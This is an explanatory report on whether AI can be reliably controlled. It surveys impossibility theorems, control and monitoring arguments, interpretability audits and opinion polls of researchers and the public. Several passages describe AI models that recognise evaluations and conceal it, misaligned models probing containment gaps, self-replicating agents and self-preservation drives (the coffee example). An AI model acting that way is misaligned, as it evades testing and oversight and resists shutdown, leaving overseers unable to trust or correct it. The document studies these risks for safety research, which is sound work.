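NP-hard means, roughly, that no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. A network with only 300 yes-or-no inputs has 2^300 possible input combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever method may avoid checking them one by one for a particular network, but no known method does so for all networks.

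Undecidable is stronger, and means that no procedure can always give the right answer, however long it runs. The standard proof supposes that a perfect checker of AI systems exists. For any computer program, someone could build an AI system that runs the program and does something forbidden if it ever finishes. That system is safe only if the program runs forever, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this, so a perfect checker cannot exist.

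These theorems rule out a universal checker. They don't show that any particular system is unsafe, or that nobody could build a system and prove it safe. Programmers often prove things about individual programs, and they make this easier by writing the programs with the proof in mind. The undecidability result also assumes unlimited time and memory. If a system must stop after a fixed number of steps, a checker could in principle run through every case, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. Großmann agrees that these are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify.

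Supporters of one research programme, Guaranteed Safe AI, would combine a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a program that checks the AI system against both, to guarantee that the system is safe. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, and that an accurate model of an open, changing society is a lot to assume. This objection seems right for an AI system that advises a government, but weaker for one that controls a chemical plant, where engineers already have good models.

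The obvious alternative to checking a system in advance is monitoring it in use. Großmann cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who construct language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful requests from innocent ones. Like the theorems about checking, this result proves that filtering can't always work. Experiments are needed to find out how often filters fail on the models people actually use.

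A natural reply to all of this is that perfection is unnecessary. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) tries to block it with a theorem that, under general conditions, any impossibility proved for perfect safety still holds when a small rate of error is allowed. But a theorem about what a checker can prove in the hardest cases leaves ordinary statistics alone. Testers can estimate how often a system fails on a given kind of input without understanding the system at all. If it passes n independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about

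3 ÷ n

After a million clean tests, then, the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million.

How reassuring that is depends on how many people use the system and what a single failure can do. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 3 in a million could mean 3,000 failures. Society can put up with 3,000 rude replies, but perhaps not with one agent that copies itself to other computers. Großmann makes the same point about scale, and adds that failures may multiply if systems can replicate or if competition favours the ones that misbehave. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that a score of 99.9% matters less than the 0.1% of cases that failed. The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but a model that recognises tests could pass a million of them and still behave differently in real use.

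Control can partly make up for this. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that containment and monitoring would stop nine out of ten catastrophes it might cause. The overall risk is then one in a thousand, although neither layer is close to perfect. Anthropic's risk report uses this kind of argument, and Großmann's mathematics doesn't refute it. But a capable misaligned model might look for gaps in its containment, so the chance of stopping it could be far below nine in ten in the cases that matter.

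Großmann's last premise is about groups of AI systems. In one experiment by Shen and colleagues, organisations made up of several AI agents met business goals better than single agents did, but scored worse on ethics. All the agents were built on models trained to follow the same written principles. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind has shown that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. Still, it is plausible that a group of well-behaved agents can behave badly, as companies of well-behaved people sometimes do. If so, technical work on single models won't be enough, and laws and institutions will also be needed.

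Großmann therefore wants to spend money now on making society more resilient, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and warns against waiting for a solution that may never come. MIRI, which wants AI development to stop until somebody has solved alignment, could accept much of the argument and conclude that the stop should be permanent, so people who believe the problem is insoluble may still disagree about what to do.

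### Signs that the methods are improving

Some of the best evidence of progress concerns models that recognise when they are being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One part of the tool turns the numbers inside the model into a description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both parts together to make the rebuilt numbers match the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

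This training doesn't force the descriptions to be true, but the researchers found that they became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model had detected that it was being evaluated but didn't say so. The team confirmed its case studies with other methods. In a separate trial, AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with the tool than with the alternatives. Seven months later, Lindsey's team still regarded monitors of this general kind as too unreliable to be the main defence.

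Defences against misuse have improved too. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still fairly often. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal that the company set in February 2026 with only "moderate confidence". By January 2027, it wanted an internal method of finding holes in its chemical and biological weapons filters that would match all the participants in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for finding them. Anthropic built an automated system, compared it with bounties on its biological weapons filters and declared the goal met in October. This was the company's own assessment, and holes still have to be fixed after they are found. But the research had an uncertain outcome and took less time than planned.

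In each of these cases, as with the training fixes that Leike describes, researchers knew what failure looked like because they had planted it or could compare their results with other people's. They have had much less success with failures that nobody has thought to look for.

### What would settle the open questions

Of the four questions about solvability, only whether reliable control exists today has a fairly firm answer. No reliable method exists for systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and even developers with commercial reasons to say they have one don't say so. Current methods are often good enough for everyday chatbot use.

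Whether a reliable method of controlling AI could exist in principle remains an open question. A capable system with a proven limit on its failures would be strong evidence that one could, if that limit held up in real use. Showing convincingly that no such method could exist would require a theorem about the systems developers could choose to build, rather than about all mathematically possible systems.

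Whether reliable control will arrive in time depends on whether safety methods improve faster than the models they have to control. Blind audits would help to measure this. One team would secretly plant a dangerous goal in a model and another would try to find it. They would repeat this with each new generation of models. If the second team succeeded less and less often, that would be a strong warning that safety methods were falling behind. If it succeeded more often, some doubt would remain, because planted goals may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

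OpenAI's decision to shelve a model bears on whether developers will use safety methods, because it shows that a leading company will sometimes accept a delay. OpenAI released its next model within about two months, so the delay may have done it little harm. It would be stronger evidence if a company held back a model for a year while its competitors released theirs.

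## How AI researchers divide on the difficulty

Most AI researchers think that alignment is harder than the other problems in their field, and safety researchers generally doubt that current work will solve it in time. These findings come from surveys in 2023 and 2024, which are already dated because the field changes so fast. The surveys from 2026 are smaller and mostly cover related subjects. None of these surveys included a direct question about whether a reliable method of control could exist, so readers have to infer researchers' views on this from answers to other questions.

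### Hard and important, but no more valuable to work on

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues emailed a survey to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. They offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. The results appeared in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

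Some of the questions concerned an argument that Stuart Russell made in 2014. With advanced AI, Russell wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system that optimises for one thing will push anything its instructions leave out to an extreme if doing so helps it reach its goal. Suppose a company tells an AI system to minimise the time of a 120-kilometre delivery in a van that can reach 160 km/h. The system drives at 160 km/h and arrives in 45 minutes. Everyone involved would have preferred a safe 90-minute trip at 80 km/h, but nobody put the risk of a crash into the instructions. The company can fix this with a speed limit. Listing everything that matters is much harder when the goal is as broad as curing a disease or running an economy, and a very capable system may be very good at finding what the list left out.

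Grace and colleagues summarised the argument and asked respondents how the problem it describes compared with other problems in AI. Of those who responded, 36% thought it was harder and another 21% thought it was much harder. As for importance, 41% considered it a very important problem, and a further 13% considered it among the most important in the field. But respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

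That combination can make sense if a researcher thinks that extra work on a very hard problem brings little progress, or that the work should wait until the systems in question exist. The answers on difficulty are also only relative, so someone who expects a solution in twenty years and someone who thinks there will never be one could both choose "much harder".

As a group, the AI researchers in the same survey were evidently not counting on a quick breakthrough in understanding AI systems, which is one of the tools for controlling them. Sixty-one percent saw less than a 40% chance that users of a typical leading system in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for its choices, and only 20% saw more than a 60% chance. The median researcher gave roughly even odds that at least some leading systems in 2043 could be trusted to explain their actions accurately.

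AI researchers have become more likely to want more work on safety. In 2016, 49% of respondents to an earlier version of the survey thought society should give AI safety research higher priority. That rose to 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023. Only 167 people answered this question in 2016, so the first figure could be off by nearly 8 points, but chance is very unlikely to explain a 21-point rise. Almost all of the rise came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so excitement over chatbots can't explain it. However, the survey defined safety research broadly enough to include policy work and ways of making models easier to interpret, so someone could want more of it without worrying much about losing control of AI.

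### The same worry at 3% and at 51%

Small changes in wording greatly changed the answers in this survey. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave half of the respondents probabilities and asked for years, and gave the other half years and asked for probabilities. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. When the survey asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, the date for a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

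Answers to questions about extinction were steadier. When asked about AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, 47% of respondents gave it at least a 10% chance. Other respondents were asked about this happening because people were unable to control advanced AI, and 51% gave that at least a 10% chance. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because it is the same outcome with a specific cause. The 4-point difference could be due to chance, but consistent answers would have shown a drop. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

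By contrast, 3% of the AI researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk as their greatest worry. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers. The response rate was 7.6%, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into 51 categories.

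Existential risk made up only 3.4% of the answers, but even the largest category, malicious use, made up only 10.6%. "Alignment and control" was a separate category, at 4.0%. If no answer fell into both it and existential risk, the two would total 7.4%, slightly more than the impact on jobs (7.1%). "Disempowerment" and "advanced AI" were also separate categories.

The wording of the question also matters. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate eleven scenarios one at a time, including one in which a powerful AI system with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. For each scenario, more than 30% said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Evidently, many researchers who would name another worry first also take the scenario about badly set goals seriously.

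O'Donovan and colleagues object that the earlier survey treated researchers as forecasters, left little room for other ways of thinking about risk and came from an organisation focused on existential risk. These are fair criticisms, and the framing effects support the first. But a question that lets respondents give only one worry is also biased, towards harms that are already happening.

### What safety researchers think of their own field

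AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in 2024. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that respondents generally did not believe alignment research was on track to solve alignment before AGI. Their most common response to a statement that it was on track was "somewhat disagree". More than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Among AI authors surveyed in 2023, only 5% said that much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 30% chose somewhat slower progress.

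The alignment researchers also predicted one another's answers, and they were more hopeful about making significant progress before AGI than their colleagues expected. This is consistent with their doubts about a solution, because significant progress may still leave the problem unsolved.

The sample may not represent the field. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone through a post on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI, so the survey has no response rate. Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more. The company also favours neglected approaches to alignment, and it took the results as support for them.

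Safety researchers disagree about whether they can learn by trial and error. Leike told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". On this view, the faults in each generation of AI show up while they are still small enough to fix. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that there isn't enough time for this before AGI arrives. Transformer reports that fewer people now expect to have to get alignment right on the first try. The disagreement still matters because a bad failure in a system that people couldn't stop could leave them no chance to try again.

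### Controllable tool or uncontrollable agent

In a survey of 111 experts, published in 2025, Field found two clusters of beliefs, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that the catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn off a badly behaved system. Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

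These clusters group statements rather than people. Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25, a level at which one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many experts combined parts of both outlooks. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

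Respondents were divided on the statement about the off switch, with 35% agreeing. Field's averages for this and four other statements are below, on a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
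| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The groups were closest on the last statement, with academics and industry staff leaning towards expecting such drives almost as much as safety researchers did. They differed much more on whether AGI is near, whether current methods lead to it and whether an off switch would work. So the label "uncontrollable agent" may make the disagreement seem more about the nature of AI, and less about timing, than it is.

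Only about seven safety researchers seem to have rated the statements, because their averages are all multiples of one-seventh. For example, an average of 1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, which five people answering 1 and two answering 2 would produce. The gap on the off switch is wide enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but seven people are too few to represent the profession.

Field also tested how well the experts knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. For example, a system told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist being switched off, even if nobody built it to fear death, because it couldn't then fetch the coffee. Of all the experts, 63% had either never heard of the term or had heard of it but knew no more. Another term was scalable oversight, meaning ways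 for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew that term at least fairly well, 15% agreed with the statement about the off switch, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 25 people knew the term that well, so the 15% is roughly four people.

Field then tried to change the experts' minds with a short text. Each expert rated nine statements, read one of four texts assigned at random, and rated the statements again. The texts were Russell's 2014 argument, Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, and a WIRED article about misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Readers found Russell's argument the most convincing. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but no text had a statistically significant effect.

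The experiment is too small to support Field's suggestion that the experts hold stable worldviews that are hard to shift. Only 87 people got past the reading stage, or about 22 for each text. With answers this spread out, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale after the reading for the difference to stand out from chance. Using the ratings from before the reading makes the test somewhat more sensitive, but a few minutes of reading could still have had a worthwhile effect that was too small for Field to detect.

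### Panels from 2026

In February 2026, 59 people who were about to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. High estimates are unsurprising from people invited to such a summit. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, an earlier survey of safety and strategy researchers, reported medians of 20% and 30% on its two questions. The field's leaders therefore don't seem to have become much more or less alarmed, though the questions differ.

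Surprisingly, only 15% chose technical safety research when asked to pick up to three of 14 areas most in need of significantly more resources. It came tenth, while advocacy and policy ranked near the top. On average, respondents leaned very slightly towards spending less on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Like the AI authors surveyed in 2023, they thought the problem was serious but didn't think more technical work on it should come first. They may have been judging what the field already funds, so their answers don't show that they consider the technical problem hopeless or nearly solved.

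In July 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, ran polls that came closer to the technical question. It put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, then opened the polls to the public on the EA Forum. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of the open poll's respondents agreed that deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from the tools researchers use to inspect a model's inner workings.

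The panel was much less sure, averaging +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5, which is indistinguishable from neutral for 14 people with such varied answers. One panellist expected an arms race, and another thought the tools would keep working as long as developers took reasonable precautions in training. The panel isn't typical, though, because about five of the 14 work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, a criticism that a reader raised and CaML accepted.

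People who would have to deal with the consequences are also divided. The survey *AI and the Future of National Security* covered 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical specialists between April and July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this subject. Among respondents, 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. This is a demanding definition of loss of control, close to the one in the international report.

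The respondents also considered a more practical question, whether the operators of a rogue AI system for cyber operations could regain control of it. Nearly half (48%) said it depended entirely on how people had built and deployed the system. Another 28% were somewhat confident, 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible, and nobody was highly confident. Saying that it depends on implementation is a reasonable engineering answer, and it implies that control is possible in at least some systems. However, the respondents were not AI researchers, and 93% of them had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy.

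### Knowledge, self-selection or different questions

In the 2023 survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The gap is much wider in one appendix table, where 71% of those who had thought a lot gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of the rest. But another table puts the median for people who had thought more at 5%. If both tables describe the same people, they can't both be right, because the median has to be above 10% when 71% of answers are. The gap between 9% and 5% is therefore safer to rely on.

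Even that gap may not come from knowledge. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about a danger because they are already concerned about it. Field's test of familiarity has the same weakness. He took the safety terms from the writings of people who worry about safety, so experts who share that worry are more likely to know them, but this tells us little about whether the worry is justified. Field also found that the most concerned experts knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could equally blame their worry on ignorance of how the systems work.

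Self-selection explains part of the difference between groups. In 2022, Karger and colleagues asked several groups of forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among specialists in existential risk. All of them answered the same question, so wording can't explain the twelvefold gap between superforecasters and existential risk specialists.

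Response bias in the surveys is harder to measure. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague and compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Only about 10% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so the sample wasn't mostly campaigners. These checks can't rule out a smaller bias, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think.

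Many apparent disagreements come from people answering different questions, even within one survey. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with people across the safety movement, reports that they often understood the same question in subtly different ways. This happened again in June 2026, when Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* whether research undervalues aligning AI to specific values relative to controlling it. One respondent called control a waste of time. Another thought it safer and easier than alignment, though less reliable, and useful for buying a few years. This respondent also complained that some people use "alignment" for a deep mathematical theory of how an agent should act, and others for an AI that behaves roughly like a well-meaning person. Alignment in the first sense could be nearly impossible even if alignment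 in the second sense were almost finished.

The July polls included footnotes to reduce the confusion, but one reader of *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) said his answers could range from strongly disagree to strongly agree depending on the definitions. Another changed an answer after learning what the organisers had meant.

Differences in wording can explain most of the gap between 3% and 51%, but not why safety researchers and academics disagree about the off switch, since Field showed both groups the same sentence. They may disagree partly because they expect different kinds of AI. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of researchers who think AGI is inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who don't. They also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement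 of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Researchers who believe this may see little point in working on how to control AGI today, because nobody yet knows what it will look like. If so, rapid progress in AI should have changed some minds since 2023, and asking similar researchers the same questions again would show whether it has.

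## What the public believes about the control of AI

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies, and most worry that AI could one day threaten human survival. Pollsters rarely ask whether anyone already knows how to control AI, so the public's view on that is much less clear. The closest evidence is a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, in which 27% of American adults trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions. This suggests that confidence is not widespread, but the question combined current and future AI, and it involved trust in companies as well as in the technology.

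Pollsters have asked hardly any questions solely about whether AI can be controlled in principle, although anyone who expects people to control it must think it can be. They have more data on whether people expect control to arrive in time (the 2023 statement about humanity) and whether they think developers would use it (questions about safety and profits). Questions about threats to human survival don't separate these beliefs, because a person might fear that no method exists, that researchers will find one too late, or that companies will ignore it.

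### What people think of today's systems

In the 2023 survey, respondents rated how far current large language models, "like ChatGPT", had various capacities. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports an average rating of 45.7 out of 100 for "maintaining human-safe goals". This is closer to a question about alignment than about control, since people might still be able to stop a model whose goals they didn't trust.

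A rating just below the middle doesn't suggest that people take the safety of chatbots for granted. But an average doesn't show how much people disagree. It would be about the same whether everyone was lukewarm and answered 46, or the public was sharply divided, with half answering 10 and the other half about 80.

It is also doubtful that respondents were judging safety in particular. Pauketat and colleagues used factor analysis, which finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. Ratings for safe goals fell into the same group as ratings for "being rational" and "being friendly with humans", and had little connection with ratings for "seeking power", which fell into a different group. Many respondents may therefore have been rating how sensible and pleasant ChatGPT seemed. To a safety researcher, a friendly manner is weak evidence of safe goals, because a power-seeking model might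 have reason to be friendly too.

The question about creators gives a firmer result, because anyone who trusts developers to control all current and future versions of an AI must also trust them to control the current ones. So in 2023 at least about a quarter of Americans (with a margin of error of 3 points) thought developers had existing AI under control. The true share was probably higher, since people who trusted developers with ChatGPT but not with its successors couldn't answer yes.

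The 27% who were confident that developers could control systems nobody had yet built are some support for the false-assurance view, because the developers themselves claim less. But the view is right only if false confidence is common, and these people were a minority.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a later analysis of the same data, makes it possible to estimate how the other 73% divided. It scores each "no" as 1, each "not sure" as 4 and each "yes" as 7, then averages this item with two others to form an index of trust in the industry. The index has a mean of 3.34, and the other two items have means of 3.42 and 3.19. The mean for the control item should therefore be

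3 × 3.34 − 3.42 − 3.19 = 3.41

With 27% answering yes, a mean of 3.41 implies that about 47% said no and 26% weren't sure. The split is approximate, because the published means are rounded and may not use the same weights as the 27%. (The paper's own table gives the item a mean of 4.84, which must be a slip. Even if nobody had said no, the mean would have been only 4.81.)

Nearly half of Americans didn't trust developers to keep control, and about a quarter had no firm view. The results don't show how many of those who said no were thinking of 2023's chatbots and how many were thinking of science fiction. It would have helped if any of the survey's 111 questions had covered whether people could switch off a misbehaving AI or whether developers understand how their own systems work.

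Widespread use of AI does not show that people think it is under control. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 68% of Americans use AI for personal purposes, up from 45% in late 2024, and 31% of employed adults say their job requires it. Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the underlying report, says that people adopt AI because it is useful or convenient, or because others expect them to, and that this is different from trusting it fully. This weakens the comparison with air travel, because an office worker who lets a chatbot draft an email risks very little compared with a passenger who trusts a plane with her life, and her manager may have told her to use the chatbot.

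### How 57% and 27% can both be right

Anthis and colleagues report that 57% of respondents to the same 2023 survey agreed that "Humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems", though fewer than half as many trusted an AI's creators to control it.

Part of the gap comes from how the institute counted people with no opinion. The 57% is a share of those who had an opinion, while the 27% is a share of everyone surveyed. If the unsure are also left out of the question about creators, the 27% becomes 27 ÷ (27 + 47), or about 36%, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. If more than about one person in eight had no opinion on the statement about humanity, fewer than half of all respondents agreed with it.

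Some people's tendency to agree with any statement probably adds to the gap, and the survey's two opposite items on regulation give a rough idea of how common that tendency is. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* reports that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development and 37% opposed it. If the same people had opinions on both items, at least 8% must have agreed with both. If those 8% would agree with almost anything, excluding them lowers agreement that humanity will control AI to about 53%.

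The rest of the gap probably comes from the wording. The question about creators covers "all" versions, which is a very demanding standard. Suppose somebody is 95% sure that a developer can control any given version of its AI, and that each version is a separate gamble. The chance that the developer controls twenty versions in a row is then

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

This person could reasonably say that she doesn't trust the creators to control every version, even though she is nearly sure about each one.

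The two items also concern different people. Humanity includes courts, regulators, armies and anyone able to cut the power, so a person could expect humanity to control AI without trusting OpenAI to do so. Respondents leaned towards agreeing that governments could effectively enforce rules on AI development, with an average of 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, even though they trusted governments less than companies, engineers or algorithms.

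People's confidence doesn't seem to come from a belief that powerful AI is far away. The median respondent expected artificial general intelligence within two years and superintelligence within five, though the survey didn't define either term, so people may have had something modest in mind.

The 57% still shouldn't be treated as a firm prediction. In the same survey, 48% of those with an opinion agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. The two shares add up to 105%, so some people apparently expected AI both to stay under control and to cause human extinction. A few may have meant that malicious people would use AI under their control to cause it. More likely, many had never thought about the subject before the survey.

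If the two results are roughly right, a common attitude in 2023 was that developers couldn't guarantee control of AI but that people would manage somehow. This attitude matters for the false-assurance view because expecting somebody to solve the problem could make people as relaxed as believing it is already solved. Telling them that no method exists today would not change that expectation, since they could agree and remain hopeful.

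### The fears of autumn 2026

By September 2026 the public was more worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The poll followed public warnings about rogue AI agents. In the Sentience Institute's survey three years earlier, 52% were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth".

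Some of that 21-point rise is probably real, but Quinnipiac's question was easier to agree with because it asked about a potential threat to survival, which may do no harm, rather than the end of the human race. Polls that repeat the same wording are a better guide to change. Reuters and Ipsos have asked since March 2026 whether AI is having a negative effect on society. Lange (2026), in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, reports that the share who think so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. Only 11% thought the effect was positive. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a 3-point rise in one month could easily be due to chance.

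Concern about survival doesn't show that people think control of AI is lacking. Someone who puts the chance of keeping control at 95% can reasonably be very concerned about the other 5%.

The Quinnipiac poll also asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Misuse is a danger even if control is perfect, because a terrorist with an obedient AI may be more dangerous than one with an unreliable AI. Even if nobody who worries most about autonomous agents thinks AI is under control, the other 67% might all think it is and fear what people will do with it. Or none of them might, since the 25% who weren't concerned about survival may doubt that AI will ever be powerful enough to threaten it. So the poll is compatible with anything from none to two-thirds of Americans believing that reliable control exists.

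CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This worry bears on alignment because it is about how AI behaves rather than how people use it, but the finding doesn't show whether people think anyone could stop such a model.

The word "control" can mislead because it has several senses. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans Want to Feel in Control of AI* (July 2026) reported that voters were more worried about AI disrupting the economy than about AI falling out of human control. But much of the article is about control in another sense, such as workers' control over what they produce and business owners' control over their data. In the same research, 86% of business owners and senior executives agreed that full ownership and control of the AI systems they use should be a priority. Few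 of them were probably thinking of a machine that resists being switched off. Members of the public asked about losing control of AI may similarly think of an employer replacing them with it.

Both this result and the 52% in Quinnipiac's poll come from questions that made people choose between two worries. As with the researchers who named a single greatest worry, the answers don't show how seriously people take the worry they didn't choose.

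### Distrust of companies or doubt about the technology

There is strong evidence that Americans distrust AI companies. In Quinnipiac's poll, 3% trusted the leaders of these companies a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much and 45% not at all. This distrust predates the warnings of September 2026, since in 2023 only 23% trusted the creators of large language models to put safety over profits. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a similar result from Bentley University and Gallup, in which 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly.

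That last figure matches the share who trusted creators to control all versions of an AI, but only by coincidence. A supermarket that uses AI to set its prices is a business using AI, but it has no part in controlling advanced models.

It is much harder to tell how far people doubt the technology itself. Two people might both distrust an AI's creators to control it. One thinks the engineers know how but their bosses will cut corners to release a product sooner. The other thinks the engineers are honest and careful but the task is beyond them. They would give the same answer but probably want different remedies. Stricter enforcement, for example, might satisfy only the first.

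Lange reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies haven't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. This result also doesn't show whether respondents worry that companies aren't trying or that no known method would work.

The table sorts the main items by what a distrustful or pessimistic answer could mean.

| Subject of the question | Source | Result | What a negative answer could mean |
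|---|---|---|---|
| Creators can control all current and future versions of an AI | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 27% yes | The technology is too hard to control, or the companies are unreliable |
| Creators put safety over profits | Sentience Institute, 2023 | 23% yes | Companies have bad priorities |
| Trust in the leaders of AI companies | Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | 24% a lot or some | The leaders are dishonest, greedy or incompetent |
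| Companies have not gone far enough to prevent serious harm | Lange, 2026 | 73% worried | Companies are not trying, or no method works |
| Humanity will be able to control powerful AI | Anthis and colleagues, 2024 | 57% agree | The technology is too hard to control, or governments and companies will fail to act |
| Language models maintain human-safe goals | Anthis and colleagues, 2024 | 45.7 out of 100 | The technology falls short |

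Only the last item is purely about technology, and it has the weakness that people may have been rating friendliness.

Statistics can separate the two kinds of distrust a little. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* treats its three items on industry as measures of trust, benevolence and competence, with control as the item on competence. If people had given those items the same answer every time, the control question would add nothing to a general measure of how much they like AI companies. The paper reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76. This is a measure of how closely a set of answers move together, and for k items with an average correlation of r it is approximately

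α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three items and an alpha of 0.76, the average correlation between items is about 0.5, so one answer accounts for about a quarter of the variation in another. Answers to a question with only three options are fairly crude, so the underlying attitudes are probably more closely linked. Still, people seem to have drawn heavily on their opinion of companies, but also on something else, when they judged whether creators could control AI.

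People's trust in the institutions behind AI could reflect their opinion of AI itself. Pauketat and colleagues measured trust in four kinds of AI and found that people who trusted the industry more tended to trust the technology more, with a correlation of 0.67. Trust in the technology was slightly higher, averaging 3.99 for large language models and 4.15 for game-playing AI on scales from 1 to 7, compared with 3.42 for companies and 3.09 for governments. The comparison is rough because people rated the technology by agreeing or disagreeing with a statement and the institutions by moving a slider. But the study also found some trust in the engineers, the algorithms and what the systems produce, all rated on the same slider as the institutions. Americans in 2023 seem to have had a somewhat better opinion of the engineering than of the companies and governments in charge.

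Party politics may also affect the answers. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll for The Economist in which 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. Whether a method of control exists isn't a partisan matter, and Democrats and Republicans probably don't differ this much in how much they know about it. Part of the 24-point gap between them probably reflects wider attitudes, such as those towards big business or the government of the day.

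### Evidence from outside the United States

European surveys show that people want AI to be managed, but they don't measure whether people think it can be. GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management* reports overwhelming agreement in Europe and the United States that AI "requires careful management". An earlier comparison in GovAI's *Appendix C* includes responses from individual European Union countries to a similar statement about AI and robots. In Austria, for example, 86% agreed, half of them totally, and 4% didn't know. That is close to the 84% of Americans who agreed with the statement about AI in 2018.

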